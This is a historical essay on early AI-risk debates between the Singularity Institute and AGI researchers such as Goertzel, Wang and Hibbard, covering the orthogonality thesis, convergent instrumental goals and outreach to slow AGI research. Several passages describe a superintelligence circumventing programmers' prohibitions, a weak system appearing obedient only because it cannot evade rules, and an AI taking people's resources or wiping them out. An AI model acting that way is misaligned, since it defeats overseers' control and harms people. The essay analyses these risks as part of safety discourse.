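- A hard takeoff is highly likely to produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist, unless it starts from an AGI designed to be provably Friendly.

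He agreed that the argument makes sense for anyone who accepts the premises.

He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible but was not convinced. He speculated that enough real-world intelligence might tend to bring a sense of connectedness with the universe, which would discourage a mind from crushing others, though he was no more certain of this than of the opposite. His simpler objection was that nobody was proposing to build a random mind, a point he had already made to Anna Salamon of the Institute when she guest-lectured in his class at Rutgers University that year. He wanted to build a mind with a Friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like architecture, raise it in a caring way and bring it into society.

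This is a good reply to the premise taken alone. If a builder can choose what kind of mind to aim for, the proportion of possible minds that are unfriendly is weak evidence of what the builder will get. But that proportion matters if builders aim badly, or if a mind slightly different from the intended one is as deadly as a very different one.

LessWrong readers argued about empathy in the comments on a post excerpting Goertzel's *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). One thought that intelligence beyond a certain point requires empathy, because an AGI that destroyed people would lose endless opportunities to cooperate with them. Another appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do 100 units of research or 100 of maintenance, and a person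 can do 1 of research or 10 of maintenance. Doing 10 units of maintenance means giving up 10 units of research for the AI, but only 1 for the person. The AI therefore gains if it can pay the person less than the value of 10 units of research to do the maintenance.

The calculation shows that an AI does better by trading with people than by ignoring them. Others in the thread pointed out that a superintelligence might also be able to turn people into something more useful. If the matter and energy that support one person could run more machinery that does 100 units an hour, the AI does better by taking those resources. The principle also leaves out the losses from dealing with slow partners. An AI might lose more by waiting for a person to finish a job than by doing it itself. Gains from trade can't protect people from an AI that can replace them with little effort.

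Goertzel disagreed more firmly about the fragility of human value. He thought human values were fairly robust because they have changed over time, already take many forms and will probably go on changing along with AGI. The Institute's supporters could have accepted all of this history, which shows that human values have survived gradual change in human beings. But no one can infer from it what would happen if a far more capable machine acted on a slightly wrong version of those values.

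He could not confidently estimate the odds of a hard takeoff, and he expected a gradual climb first. He also had no strong sense of how a takeoff would end if it began from an AGI that was apparently friendly but not provably so. The outcome probably depended on many features of the AGI, which researchers would identify by experimenting with early systems over years and decades. In the meantime, he worried much more about nasty people using early AGIs for mass destruction.

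Goertzel's objection was that showing something scary to be possible is very different from showing it to be likely. Write *h* for the chance of a hard takeoff and *b* for the chance that a takeoff from an unproven design kills everyone. Leaving aside disasters that need no hard takeoff, the chance of extinction is

*h* × *b*.

If both probabilities are 0.95, their product is about 0.90 and the Scary Idea is roughly right. If both are 0.5, the product is 0.25. Goertzel would then have been right to call the claim overconfident, but most people would still refuse to take a one-in-four risk of killing everybody. He complained that Salamon and others retreated, when pressed, from near-certainty to the platitude that the risk was not zero, but he gave no figures that would rule out a risk somewhere in the middle.

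He did argue that holding back does harm, because people die every day of diseases that an AGI might help to cure, and other dangerous technologies are advancing at the same time. He suspected that humanity's best hope of getting through the century was to create advanced AGIs that could help. When people compared his work to mass murder, he replied, half joking, that if they avoided building beneficial AGI because of speculative concerns, they were killing his grandmother.

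### Proof or experiment

Goertzel doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. A mathematical proof applies to a physical computer only through assumptions about physics, and physicists revise those. Even a perfect proof that a system will pursue a goal *G* would be no use until somebody had defined safety precisely enough to serve as *G*. He thought people understand their values mostly through habit, empathy and memories of particular situations, so they would convey them best by living and working with an AGI, a process that is hard to formalise. He called Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition "a great SF notion" but incredibly infeasible.

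He also expected any AGI that ran on realistic hardware to be somewhat unpredictable. He thought his own theoretical design, GOLEM, was a possible path to a provably safe AGI, and closer to one than anything the Institute had made public, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical.

He offered a sequence of steps in place of proof. Researchers would build early AGI systems such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video-game characters and robot maids. They would study the ethics and thinking of these systems and use what they found to develop a theory of both. Humanity, knowing far more than anyone did in 2010, would then decide together what to do. It might go ahead with a superhuman AI, pause because of the risks, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and prevent AGI or other technologies from going wrong.

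Goertzel recognised that anyone who held the Scary Idea would object that an early system might take off during the experiments, but he did not believe it. His plan therefore depends on the gradual progress he expected and on people being able to stop at the end of it. The pause is hard to reconcile with his statement later in the same essay that humanity was not going to halt technological progress voluntarily, whatever he or anyone else decided.

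### Can a very capable machine keep a stupid goal?

Between January and May 2012, Goertzel debated these questions in writing with Muehlhauser, who by then ran the Institute. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), they began by agreeing on a good deal. Both thought AGI was likely that century, saw it as a potential existential risk, and believed that making it go well would take careful effort.

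Their disagreement about goals arose from the example of a machine with the goal of reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel defined intelligence, for his own AGI work, as achieving complex goals in complex environments. On that definition the choice of goal doesn't matter, so such a machine could be extremely intelligent. Yet he felt that its goal was stupid and somehow out of harmony with the cosmos, and he wanted a better account of intelligence that would explain why.

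Muehlhauser did not know what "stupid" could mean here. The goal was stupid by human standards, but it did not conflict with either man's definition of intelligence. He suggested dropping the word and asking whether such a machine would decide to change its goal. He thought this unlikely, for reasons Steve Omohundro had given. A machine considering a new goal has to judge the change by its current goal. If it stops pursuing Mickey Mouse shapes, there will be fewer of them, so the change looks bad.

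Goertzel replied that a Mickey Mouse machine might not be possible. He argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real system would probably do much of its thinking through implicit processes that interact with the world in complicated ways, and its goals might then drift. He roughly defined a stupid goal as one that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to have after dealing flexibly with the universe and revising its top-level goals based on experience. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument that the machine was impossible, but said that the Institute had none that it was possible, even though it paid people to think about such things full-time.

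In April, Muehlhauser and Goertzel moved on to a paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, 2012). Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with any final goal. Goertzel asked who cared about "in principle" and proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that the two are highly correlated in practice. Bostrom had suggested that a superintelligence that valued only calculating the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. Goertzel thought that if people built a machine with the pi goal and connected it to the real world, it would very likely end up pursuing something less idiotic.

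A reader pointed out that pi was a poor example, because plenty of intelligent people devote themselves to it and the work leads them into supercomputer design, statistics and the proof of theorems. Another reader came closer to supporting Goertzel's argument. A machine gets information about the world only through its sensors, which cannot measure the number of paperclips in the universe. A paperclip-making AI might therefore meet its goal by putting one clip in a box of mirrors, where its sensors would register many. This reader thought that giving a machine a goal about the world itself was an additional and very hard problem.

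They also disagreed about convergent instrumental goals, which would help an agent achieve almost any final goal. An agent that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to prove theorems would both benefit from having more resources and from nobody altering their goals. Goertzel accepted that these would be useful for a wide range of goals, but denied that many agents would therefore pursue them. He thought that followed only if a process like natural selection had produced the agents. He also pointed out that Bostrom wrote of "a wide range" of goals, which is a much weaker claim than one about nearly all feasible goals.

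Muehlhauser answered that planning is enough. An intelligent system works out how to reach its goals instead of following fixed rules, so it will find the useful steps whether or not evolution shaped it. Programmers could forbid some of those steps, but a superhuman AGI would see that it could better reach its goals by inventing a way around the prohibition. He gave the example of a machine built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The machine would simply be very good at solving the problem by whatever means were necessary.

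Muehlhauser was right on the narrow point, since a planner can find a useful plan without any selection. His example also raises a difficulty for the experiments Goertzel wanted to run. A weak system may obey a rule only because it isn't capable of getting around it, and its makers could easily mistake that obedience for good character.

Goertzel's stronger objection was that a superhuman mind might not be a planner of this kind at all. He compared people who describe such a mind in terms of optimisation to a dog that thinks of a human as "an eating and mating power". The dog would be right about some things but miss most of what its owner does. But if humans understand so little about these minds, they have less reason to be confident that one raised properly will turn out benevolent. Goal drift doesn't offer much reassurance either, because a machine that drifts away from Mickey Mouse need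 not drift towards anything that people value, and one that began with good goals could drift away from them too.

On 1 May Muehlhauser wrote that the discussion had reached diminishing returns, and he referred readers to Bostrom and Omohundro. One commenter on the first part thought that people on LessWrong tended to picture an AGI as a computer program, while Goertzel and those like him pictured some AGIs as partly like persons. The commenter wanted each side to start from the kind of AI the other had in mind.

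### An argument nobody had written down

They got further on whether the Institute had ever made its case properly. Goertzel said he had had much the same argument with Emerson, then Yudkowsky and Vassar, and later other supporters. They told him he would find the reasons in Yudkowsky's blog if he studied it long and hard enough. After the 2010 essay, Michael Anissimov, a long-time member of the Institute's staff, had promised to write up a systematic argument, but he had not yet done so. Goertzel would have been satisfied with a careful philosophical paper like David Chalmers's on the singularity, and did not insist on mathematics.

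He asked the Institute to do one of three things in public: repudiate the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was a common intuition among its members for which no such argument existed.

Muehlhauser wrote that the Scary Idea was a commonly held view at the Institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He shared Goertzel's frustration, and thought that Bostrom and Yudkowsky could have written a paper like Chalmers's ten years earlier. He planned to write up clear arguments for whatever he ended up believing, which might not be the Scary Idea.

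Since joining the staff in September 2011, he had co-written two papers on the basics. Goertzel found the main one agreeable but unexciting. It argued that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion *could* destroy everything people value, which hardly anyone in their circle disputed, but it left out the claim that such an explosion almost certainly would.

Some readers could not see what the argument was missing. One of them summarized it in a few lines: a hard takeoff makes an AI enormously powerful very quickly; its goals become fixed along the way; unless those goals include every value that matters to people, the results will be horrible; and there is little to no chance that an AI will arrive at human values by itself. The summary is clear and short, but it gives a builder who rejects the premises no new reason to accept the argument. Goertzel had doubted that a hard takeoff was likely,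 that human value was fragile and that a machine's goals would stay fixed, so he needed reasons to believe each of these claims.

Goertzel said he would stop his work and do something else if anyone gave him a rational argument that it would most probably destroy humanity. The Institute had known him for years, funded his project and given him a title, yet its director now agreed that it had never published a paper making that argument. Goertzel might have rejected such a paper anyway. He called himself a stubborn maverick who would trust his own intuition over someone else's, and he suspected that trying to write the argument down would reveal huge holes in it.

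In his closing remarks he applied the same standard to himself. He had a strong intuition that OpenCog could become a human-level intelligence and would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but he could only defend by reason the claim that this seemed plausible. He added that a rough intuition, though often reason enough to start a project, is rarely reason enough to stop someone else's.

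### Nine ways to improve the odds

Goertzel had meanwhile published proposals with Joel Pitt, the part-time developer whom the Institute had paid in 2008. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) argued that no one could guarantee how beings far more intelligent than humans would behave, but that builders could still make a good outcome more likely. They admitted that nobody could estimate how much difference their measures would make.

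They preferred open development, without claiming to prove that it was safer. They thought that more people checking public code would find more faults, and they distrusted self-appointed elites, whose members might defect or whose leaders might fall under someone else's control. But terrorists could copy an open project and turn it into something terrible. Few terrorist groups had made much use of dangerous knowledge that was already public, apparently because their members seldom had the skills, but nobody could say how far that would hold for AGI.

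Their first proposals are about how an AGI would learn ethics. They matched six kinds of memory to six parts of ethical judgement. An AGI should be able to compare a situation with earlier ones, feel something of what another person feels, reason from principles, act well out of habit, notice when an ethical question has come up, and keep its own goals in order. They proposed that its teachers use all of these and suit the lessons to its stage of development, since a young system that has not yet learned to share would not benefit from a lecture on the nature of justice. With OpenCog, they planned to have human players teach characters in a game world through example, reward, reproach and explanation.

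They recommended giving an AGI a few explicit top-level goals, from which it would derive others, rather than copying human motivation. Much of human empathy comes from having a body and parents, which a robot or a game character lacks, and people with unchecked power often abuse it. The top-level goals should be fairly stable, and designers could help by embedding each one in a network of related concepts, so that its influence would survive even if the goal itself were removed. OpenCog would also do some things spontaneously, without any explicit goal, and they expected this to alarm people who wanted proof.

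This proposal is hard to reconcile with what Goertzel told Muehlhauser. In their dialogue, he argued that a superintelligence would not stay devoted to Mickey Mouse shapes because its goals would drift, but in the paper he and Pitt wanted goals to remain stable. Both positions could hold if a system keeps sensible goals and loses stupid ones, but Goertzel had no rigorous argument for that claim.

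They also proposed slowing down the early stages of self-improvement by keeping people and other AGIs closely involved. An AGI that consults others before each change is presumably less likely to go wrong unnoticed. But they said this requires the AGI to want to consult others. It must also still want to after changing itself, and Yudkowsky's worry about errors accumulating over many rewrites would apply to this desire as much as to any other.

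Several of the nine ways concern where an AGI's goals would come from. The authors wanted to connect AGI closely to the "Global Brain", the whole system of people, computers and communications, so that it could learn from many people at once and gather their views. They accepted that the internet tends to sort people into like-minded groups, so they proposed online versions of a method used to help end apartheid peacefully in South Africa, in which opponents explore possible futures together in great detail. The result, which they called Coherent Blended Volition, would be a new set of values in which everyone could recognise enough of their own. Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition would leave most of this work to a machine, but the authors thought people should do it themselves. They also saw no strong reason to expect everyone's extrapolated wishes to converge.

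They also suggested creating a community of AGIs with similar ethics, which could correct any member that went wrong. They conceded that this would offer no protection if one member went through a hard takeoff while its ethics changed, because the others would be too weak to respond. Much of the programme has the same limitation, because teaching an AGI lessons suited to its stage of development, involving humans in its changes and having its peers correct it all take time, and a hard takeoff would leave very little.

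By 2012, four years after the Institute's first payment, OpenCog had hardly begun the experiments in machine ethics that were supposed to justify working on real systems. In January Goertzel estimated that maybe 50% of the design had been implemented. Its game characters had motives such as keeping up their energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company, but Goertzel and Pitt wrote that they had not chosen even the social motives specifically to promote friendliness. The two were still trying to understand how such motives interact. The Institute might have pressed for the experiments, but it had left the project three years earlier.

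The last two recommendations are to advance AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics together, in a measured way, and to develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later. Goertzel and Pitt feared that as the technical infrastructure improved, people less concerned with ethics could rush ahead by brute force. They also argued that governments were very unlikely to ban AGI, particularly after a striking advance made its value obvious. If they were right, the pause Goertzel had included among humanity's options in 2010 would become hardest to arrange just when his experiments had produced a system worth worrying about, and anyone who wanted to continue could start from the published code.

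## Persuading AGI researchers to take the risk seriously

Goertzel had said that a good enough argument would make him stop work. In a short LessWrong post, *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers* (2012), Muehlhauser described some ways to make other AGI researchers worry too, including talking to them and writing introductory papers for them. The Institute was also studying scientists who had dropped a dangerous topic, or turned to activism, because of what their work might lead to. It hoped to learn what makes a scientist worried enough to act.

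Muehlhauser wanted to reach highly competent people who were working on something close to AGI. He named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT; Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who was trying to simulate the brain; and Shane Legg of DeepMind.

Muehlhauser gave his reasons that spring in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, a written exchange with Bill Hibbard (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012). He thought that a few people did the most promising AGI work, so changing a few minds might delay key insights by years or decades. Somebody would have found general relativity without Einstein, he wrote, but it might have taken a few decades longer.

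This argument depends heavily on how many people could make the discovery. Suppose that *n* researchers work independently and that each finds the key idea at a constant rate of *r* per year. The expected wait is

1 / (*nr*) years,

and if one of them gives up, it becomes 1 / ((*n* − 1)*r*). With five researchers and a rate of 1/50 each, the wait rises from 10 years to 12.5. With fifty researchers and a rate of 1/500 each, it rises from 10 years to about 10.2, so persuading one person buys two or three months. Yudkowsky's picture of a mob accumulating small tricks is much closer to the fifty than to the five.

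The programme was also small. Muehlhauser reviewed the Institute's goals one by one in *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* (2012), and none was specifically about persuading AGI researchers. The closest was to publish clearer arguments for an academic audience. In July 2012, his series of dialogues, listed in *Muehlhauser Interview Series On AGI* (2012), consisted of exchanges with Goertzel, Pei Wang and Hibbard, none of whom was on his list of people to reach. Yudkowsky planned to attend the 2011 AGI conference, which Google was hosting, but according to notes from Open Philanthropy (2011) he hoped to make connections there for a future Friendly AI team, which is recruitment rather than persuasion.

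Persuading a researcher can mean three different things. Researchers can agree that AGI might be dangerous and go on working exactly as before. They can recommend the Institute to colleagues, which may help its reputation but needn't affect their own projects. Or they can change their research by dropping a topic, publishing less or taking up safety. Muehlhauser's hope of delaying key insights requires a change in research, and neither agreement nor a recommendation is good evidence of such a change.

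### Scientists who changed course

The Institute's historical study seems to have become *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists*, which was on LessWrong by February 2013. Vincent Fagot did the research. The article tells the stories of about a dozen people, including two of Muehlhauser's three original examples, the physicist Joseph Rotblat and the biochemist Paul Berg. It omits the third, Michael Michaud, who resigned from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence partly because he worried about contacting aliens. The article leaves readers to decide which approaches succeeded and does not try to explain what moves scientists to act, so it gave the Institute useful examples but not the answer it was looking for.

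Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German atomic bomb and thought that an Allied one would deter its use. Then General Leslie Groves remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, and by 1944 it was apparent that Germany would not build one. Rotblat asked to leave because he could see that his reason for doing the work no longer held. Most AGI builders did not have a specific reason that events could remove in this way. Goertzel, for example, wanted AGI to cure diseases, and that reason would hold for as long as people were dying of them.

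Berg's case looks more promising for persuasion. By 1972 he was preparing to put the genome of SV40, a virus with tentative links to cancer, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a fellow scientist, heard about the experiment and helped convince him to halt it, since the new strain might infect people in the laboratory and spread. Berg then called for a temporary moratorium on such research, and in 1975 about 140 experts met at Asilomar to agree on guidelines. Pollack objected to one experiment, and Berg could stop it, keep his career and later do research under the new rules. The Institute was asking for much more, because it objected to the whole aim of an AGI project and had no laboratory rules to offer in exchange.

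Personal closeness doesn't guarantee success either. The chemist Clara Immerwahr repeatedly failed to talk her husband, Fritz Haber, out of developing chemical weapons. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, is the closest example of what the Institute hoped for, since books and a conversation changed his mind. He met Ray Kurzweil at a conference in 1998, read a preprint of Kurzweil's next book, and in 2000 published a widely read article calling for limits on the most dangerous technologies. But Joy wasn't building AGI, and he later went into venture capital.

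Some scientists have examined a catastrophic risk from their own work without an outside campaign. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* covers the fear within the Manhattan Project that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. The physicists could study that risk with equations, but in 2012 nobody could do the same for an AGI, which is partly why Goertzel kept asking for an argument.

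Muehlhauser also gave Hibbard the example of Leó Szilárd, who moved from physics to molecular biology after he saw the horror of atomic weapons. He made that move after the war, too late to prevent the bomb, so his earlier attempts to persuade other physicists are more relevant. Katja Grace later examined those attempts for MIRI. *New report* (2015), MIRI's summary of her findings, says that Szilárd caused many sensitive results in nuclear science to go unpublished. The effort largely ended when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to suppress a paper on the neutrons that fission releases, and its publication led several powers to start weapons programmes. Szilárd probably slowed the German project, though that may not have mattered much, because it fell far behind for other reasons. MIRI cautioned that nobody had independently vetted these conclusions.

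Leo Szilard's part in starting the American atomic bomb project is uncertain. The LessWrong history calls him instrumental in the Manhattan Project because of the letter he and Einstein sent to President Roosevelt. Grace found that the letter led to an advisory committee, but that the committee does not appear to have caused the work to speed up later.

None of this shows how often persuasion works, because a list of scientists who changed course leaves out everyone who heard a similar warning and carried on. There could be hundreds of them for each scientist like Rotblat. The only would-be AGI builder Muehlhauser mentioned to Hibbard was Yudkowsky, who had changed his own mind over several years.

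### Wang and Hibbard

Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, edited the field's journal. At the start of his April 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, he agreed, depending on what "AGI" meant, with the points about AGI and its risks that Goertzel had already accepted (Muehlhauser and Wang 2012). This was the agreement that outreach was supposed to produce. But when Muehlhauser asked about his own conclusion that people should therefore speed up safety research and slow down capability research, Wang said it was wrong.

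Wang's reasons came from his definition of intelligence, which was the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. The behaviour of such a system depends on its body, motives and experience as well as its design. Like Goertzel, he thought nobody could prove in advance that it would be safe. He thought researchers should use their best judgement and learn more about all related topics. He also thought people were very unlikely to make AGI safe before they had the right idea of what it was and how to build it.

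Muehlhauser asked whether the principle that more research always brings more safety also applied to viruses. The virologist Ron Fouchier had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus, and Muehlhauser asked whether people should vigorously research how to make it even deadlier. Wang answered that nobody currently had the evidence or argument to ask others to slow down for the sake of safety. He did not object to the Institute promoting its own line of research and trying to attract people to it.

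The flu comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone already agreed that a deadlier flu would be dangerous, whereas the danger from a typical AGI was in dispute. But if convincing evidence can come only from advanced systems, as Wang's standard requires, researchers will have no grounds for slowing down until they have built something that might be dangerous. Waiting that long is very risky if an early system can rapidly become far more capable, though it is reasonable if early systems fail in small ways.

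They also disagreed about what anyone could usefully do in 2012. Wang could not see what safety work could be done without "baby AGIs" to study. Muehlhauser suggested working out how to extract a coherent set of preferences from humans, which would be useful for almost any AGI design. After less than two weeks, Wang wrote that they had made their different beliefs clear and that trying to convince each other was not an efficient use of their time.

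Hibbard, by contrast, was by then an emeritus scientist at Wisconsin with a paper under review on how to define an AI's goals so as to avoid certain failures, and he called the Institute's main introductory paper excellent. He wanted more safety research but thought it impossible to slow capability research, because businesses, investors, politicians, armies and doctors all had strong reasons to want better AI. He thought any effort to slow that research would be better put into safety. He also feared an AI escaping human control less than one that faithfully served a few rich and powerful people and dominated everyone else for them.

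He argued that people should be less afraid of extinction because a machine clever enough to threaten humanity is also clever enough to learn what people value. Nearly every reasonable person rates human extinction as about the worst thing that could happen, so a utility function that combines people's values should assign it a similarly low value. An AI with that function would not kill everyone for their atoms, since the loss would far outweigh any gain.

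Muehlhauser replied that the ability to learn human values does not give a machine any motive to act on them. He wrote that getting the first superintelligence to do so would be like making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant. He also thought that people were too confused about the terms to write the goal down. For example, it was unclear whether an uploaded mind or a person with heavy brain enhancements would count as human.

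Hibbard's argument has some force on the narrow question of extinction, because even a rough average of human values would probably count against killing everyone. But he assumed an AI that already had a utility function made from human values, and Muehlhauser doubted that anyone knew how to build one. Hibbard conceded that he had no proof of a solution and attributed their disagreement to different intuitions. By July he had reworded his claim slightly, and both men were happy to end the discussion.

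Neither dialogue seems to have changed anyone's research. Hibbard continued to work on the subject, and his web page, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, lists an invited talk on AI safety and ethics from 2020. But he was already doing such work when Muehlhauser wrote to him, so the Institute can't take credit for persuading him.

A commenter who worked with the Future of Humanity Institute had said that getting AGI people to admit there might be safety issues was over 90% of the battle. Wang and Hibbard admitted it at once, as Goertzel had, but they still rejected the Institute's advice on what to do. This suggests that in this small circle most of the persuading remained to be done after the admission. Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong contributor, asked a wider range of AI researchers about AI risk in 2011 and 2012. Such a survey can reveal opinions that three dialogues would miss, but it shows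 only whether a researcher agreed, not whether anyone had persuaded him or whether he worked differently afterwards.

### What Moshe Looks endorsed

Agreement was less certain outside that circle. In May 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, about the Institute. In the transcript, which both men edited (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn says that the AI developers he had talked to weren't necessarily aware of the problem of Friendly AI. He had first learned of the problem from the Institute, and he considered pointing it out to be the Institute's most important contribution by far.

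He then quoted Moshe Looks, whom he called the lead AGI developer at Google. Looks had told AI developers at an Oxford conference that they "really should listen to what Eliezer Yudkowsky says", even if it was annoying to admit that he was right.

This is a good endorsement, if Tallinn quoted it accurately. Looks worked on AGI at a company with enormous resources, and he was recommending Yudkowsky to other AI developers, whose respect he presumably wanted to keep. His seniority is harder to establish. Yudkowsky also described him as head of AGI research at Google, in a passage that Muehlhauser quoted in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012). But the Lifeboat Foundation's undated biography, *Dr. Moshe Looks*, gives the more modest title of "Software Designer and Researcher". He may have held different positions at different times, or people at the Institute may have given an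 informal role a grand title.

LessWrong readers also questioned whether the head of Google's AGI team, probably Looks, supported the Institute at all. One commented under Muehlhauser's 2012 proposal that the team's head had told him in January that he was merely aware of it. Someone can recommend Yudkowsky's arguments without supporting his organisation, so both reports could be true. Another reader asked, more usefully, whether he had done anything to make his team's work less dangerous. Tallinn had mentioned no such change when he quoted the remark to Karnofsky. There is therefore evidence that Looks agreed with Yudkowsky and spoke up for him, but not that he changed his research.

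Karnofsky had complained that the Institute lacked impressive endorsements. Muehlhauser replied that this was generally true and that, as far as he knew, the Institute hadn't tried very hard to get them. He was prouder that the leading AI textbook now had several pages on AI risk and discussed Yudkowsky's work. Students all over the world would read those pages, though a textbook's authors can discuss an idea without accepting it.

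### Looking like cranks

A reader of Muehlhauser's proposal thought the Institute could do far more harm through outreach to AGI researchers than through any other project. He argued that if its people looked like cranks without realising it, they would teach these researchers to associate worry about AI with crankery. He accused them of using advanced concepts they only half understood, which impresses laymen but puts off experts.

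The commenter's example was Yudkowsky's case for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. Yudkowsky argued partly that this theory is simpler because a shorter computer program could generate it. The commenter objected that the program has to predict what one particular observer sees, so it also needs code to pick out that observer's branch, which the argument leaves out. Others replied that rival interpretations need similar extra code to specify which random outcome occurred, and that such a subtle disagreement was no reason to condemn an entire organisation. The commenter answered that he didn't care whether many-worlds was true. His concern was that an expert who found one argument this sloppy would expect the arguments about AI to be sloppy too, even if the expert already believed that AI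 was dangerous.

Wang and Hibbard don't fit this prediction. They argued with Muehlhauser as they might have with any colleague, and Hibbard praised the Institute's publications and its Summits. But both men belonged to the AGI community, where strange ideas were common. Markram or Tenenbaum might have reacted differently.

Dario Amodei, an outside scientist who joined the 2011 call with Tallinn, said the framework of friendly and unfriendly AI was so vague that it probably wouldn't apply to what actually happened. Muehlhauser agreed a year later that the Institute's arguments were often vague. He also admitted that its subject reminded people of science fiction and apocalyptic religion, and that it had earned some bad reputation that a new organisation would not have.

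Supporters could make persuasion harder. In the comments on the Wang dialogue, one reader was indignant that such an intelligent man could compare raising an AGI to raising a child. Another replied that researchers trying to copy the brain would find the comparison obvious, and told him to think how ridiculous his comment must sound to them. The first reader said that other people's sense of absurdity gave him no reason to reconsider every argument he had seen. That may be a sound rule for deciding what to believe, but it is a very poor way to persuade a professor.

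Muehlhauser tried to answer the charge of crankery through academic publication, and reported that the Institute had more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all previous years combined. He also relied on the Future of Humanity Institute, whose place at Oxford gave the subject credibility that his own organisation lacked. These were sensible responses, but they didn't address the objection of another reader, who described the whole effort as propaganda to make competitors slow down and thought organisations were more likely to take advice from their customers. Better papers couldn't remove that suspicion as long as Muehlhauser's organisation hoped to build an AI itself.

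### A convinced researcher still needs a job

An AGI researcher who accepted the whole argument in 2012 could resign, as Rotblat had, but he had almost nowhere to go if he wanted to apply his knowledge to safety. Rotblat went on to apply nuclear physics to medicine and became a professor at a London medical college, and Szilárd moved into molecular biology. The Institute thought it would need at least a few million dollars a year to form a Friendly AI team. Muehlhauser acknowledged that it needed researchers who would accept non-profit salaries and give up the advancement they could expect at a university.

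The argument must have been harder to accept for researchers whose careers depended on building AI. A young scientist with a grant to build learning systems would have had to accept that the work he had trained for was dangerous, with no other obvious way to earn a living. He could more comfortably agree that the risk was real and leave it to somebody else.

Muehlhauser told Hibbard that his own biggest problem was the shortage of good researchers working on AGI safety, and asked how to attract more. Hibbard was fairly hopeful. The mathematical theory of AGI had grown quickly since 2005, and the AGI conferences and Wang's journal now gave researchers respectable places to publish, including on safety. He thought that if more AI experts spoke publicly about the risks, young researchers and funding agencies might follow. That would have helped, but publishing in a journal didn't provide a salary.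 Hibbard could write about whatever he liked because he had already retired.

### A few sympathetic experts

One commenter on the 2012 proposal suggested giving up broad outreach and concentrating on the few AI researchers most sympathetic to the Institute's position, who could correct its mistakes and tell it how to persuade the rest. The man who had warned about crankery called this biased and circular, because an Institute that took advice only from people who already agreed with it would hear its own opinions repeated and count them as evidence.

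Both points are right, because they are about different uses of the same people. A friendly expert such as Looks could have explained which arguments put his colleagues off, and they might have listened to him when they would not listen to Muehlhauser. But he would have been a poor judge of whether the Institute was right. To judge that, it needed people like Wang, who accepted that safety was important but thought the Institute's approach had no solid scientific foundation. A small programme could include both kinds of researcher, and this one had published only three dialogues by July 2012, so too much breadth was not a problem.

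The number of people the Institute had to persuade also depended on the kind of safety methods it could invent. Jacob Steinhardt made this point in an October 2013 conversation, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). He argued that if builders have to design for safety from the beginning, the technical work is smallest but much more outreach is needed, because every serious project has to accept the idea early. More technical work could allow builders to add safety later in a project, so fewer of them would need to care about it at the start.

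Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make an AGI project safe late in its development. He had never had much hope of approaching a project that was about to destroy the world and giving its members results that would make their AI safe. He thought they would need to have worked from the start with far more concern than he saw in any existing project. By Steinhardt's reasoning, this should have made early persuasion more urgent. Yudkowsky concluded the opposite because he did not expect the rest of the world to handle the problem, and he said the community MIRI was gathering was there more to do research than to influence other people.

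Muehlhauser had also moved towards technical work by then, partly because academics were more interested in it than in strategy essays. In 2014 the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, announced that it would keep reducing its public outreach. It would leave most of that work to groups at Oxford, Cambridge and MIT, and to Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the textbook that had pleased Muehlhauser two years earlier.

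## Slowing or discouraging AGI research

In his outreach, Muehlhauser asked AGI researchers to worry about what their own projects might do. Wei Dai thought this excused most of them from worrying, because hardly any single project was likely to do anything terrible. *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* (Dai, 2012) begins with a parody of the typical AI researcher, written by Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute. The researcher finds the danger fascinating, explains that his own work has no chance of producing a superintelligent AGI, and says he'll therefore continue.

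Dai partly blamed the phrase "AI risk". It suggests a small chance of a sudden disaster, such as a physics experiment destroying the Earth, so anyone whose work is unlikely to cause one can feel innocent. He thought the real problem was how to build or become a superintelligence that shares human values. Since this seemed very difficult, he considered any progress bad if it brought the deadline closer without helping to solve the problem.

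Suppose a thousand researchers each bring AGI forward by one week. Each sees no harm come from their own work and can truthfully say it made almost no difference, but together they have removed about nineteen years in which people might have solved the safety problem.

Dai's argument is a better case for opposing AGI research than the Scary Idea, because it needs fewer of the premises that Goertzel had rejected. Dai thought it mattered little whether an intelligence explosion was possible, whether a superintelligence could have any possible goal, or how certain it was that an unfriendly one would destroy civilisation. To dismiss the problem, someone would have to argue that even a modest superintelligence was impossible, that the future would be close to the best possible if everyone just carried on with their own research, or that people don't much care about the far future. Dai also counted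 it as a loss if everyone survived but the future was far worse than it could have been.

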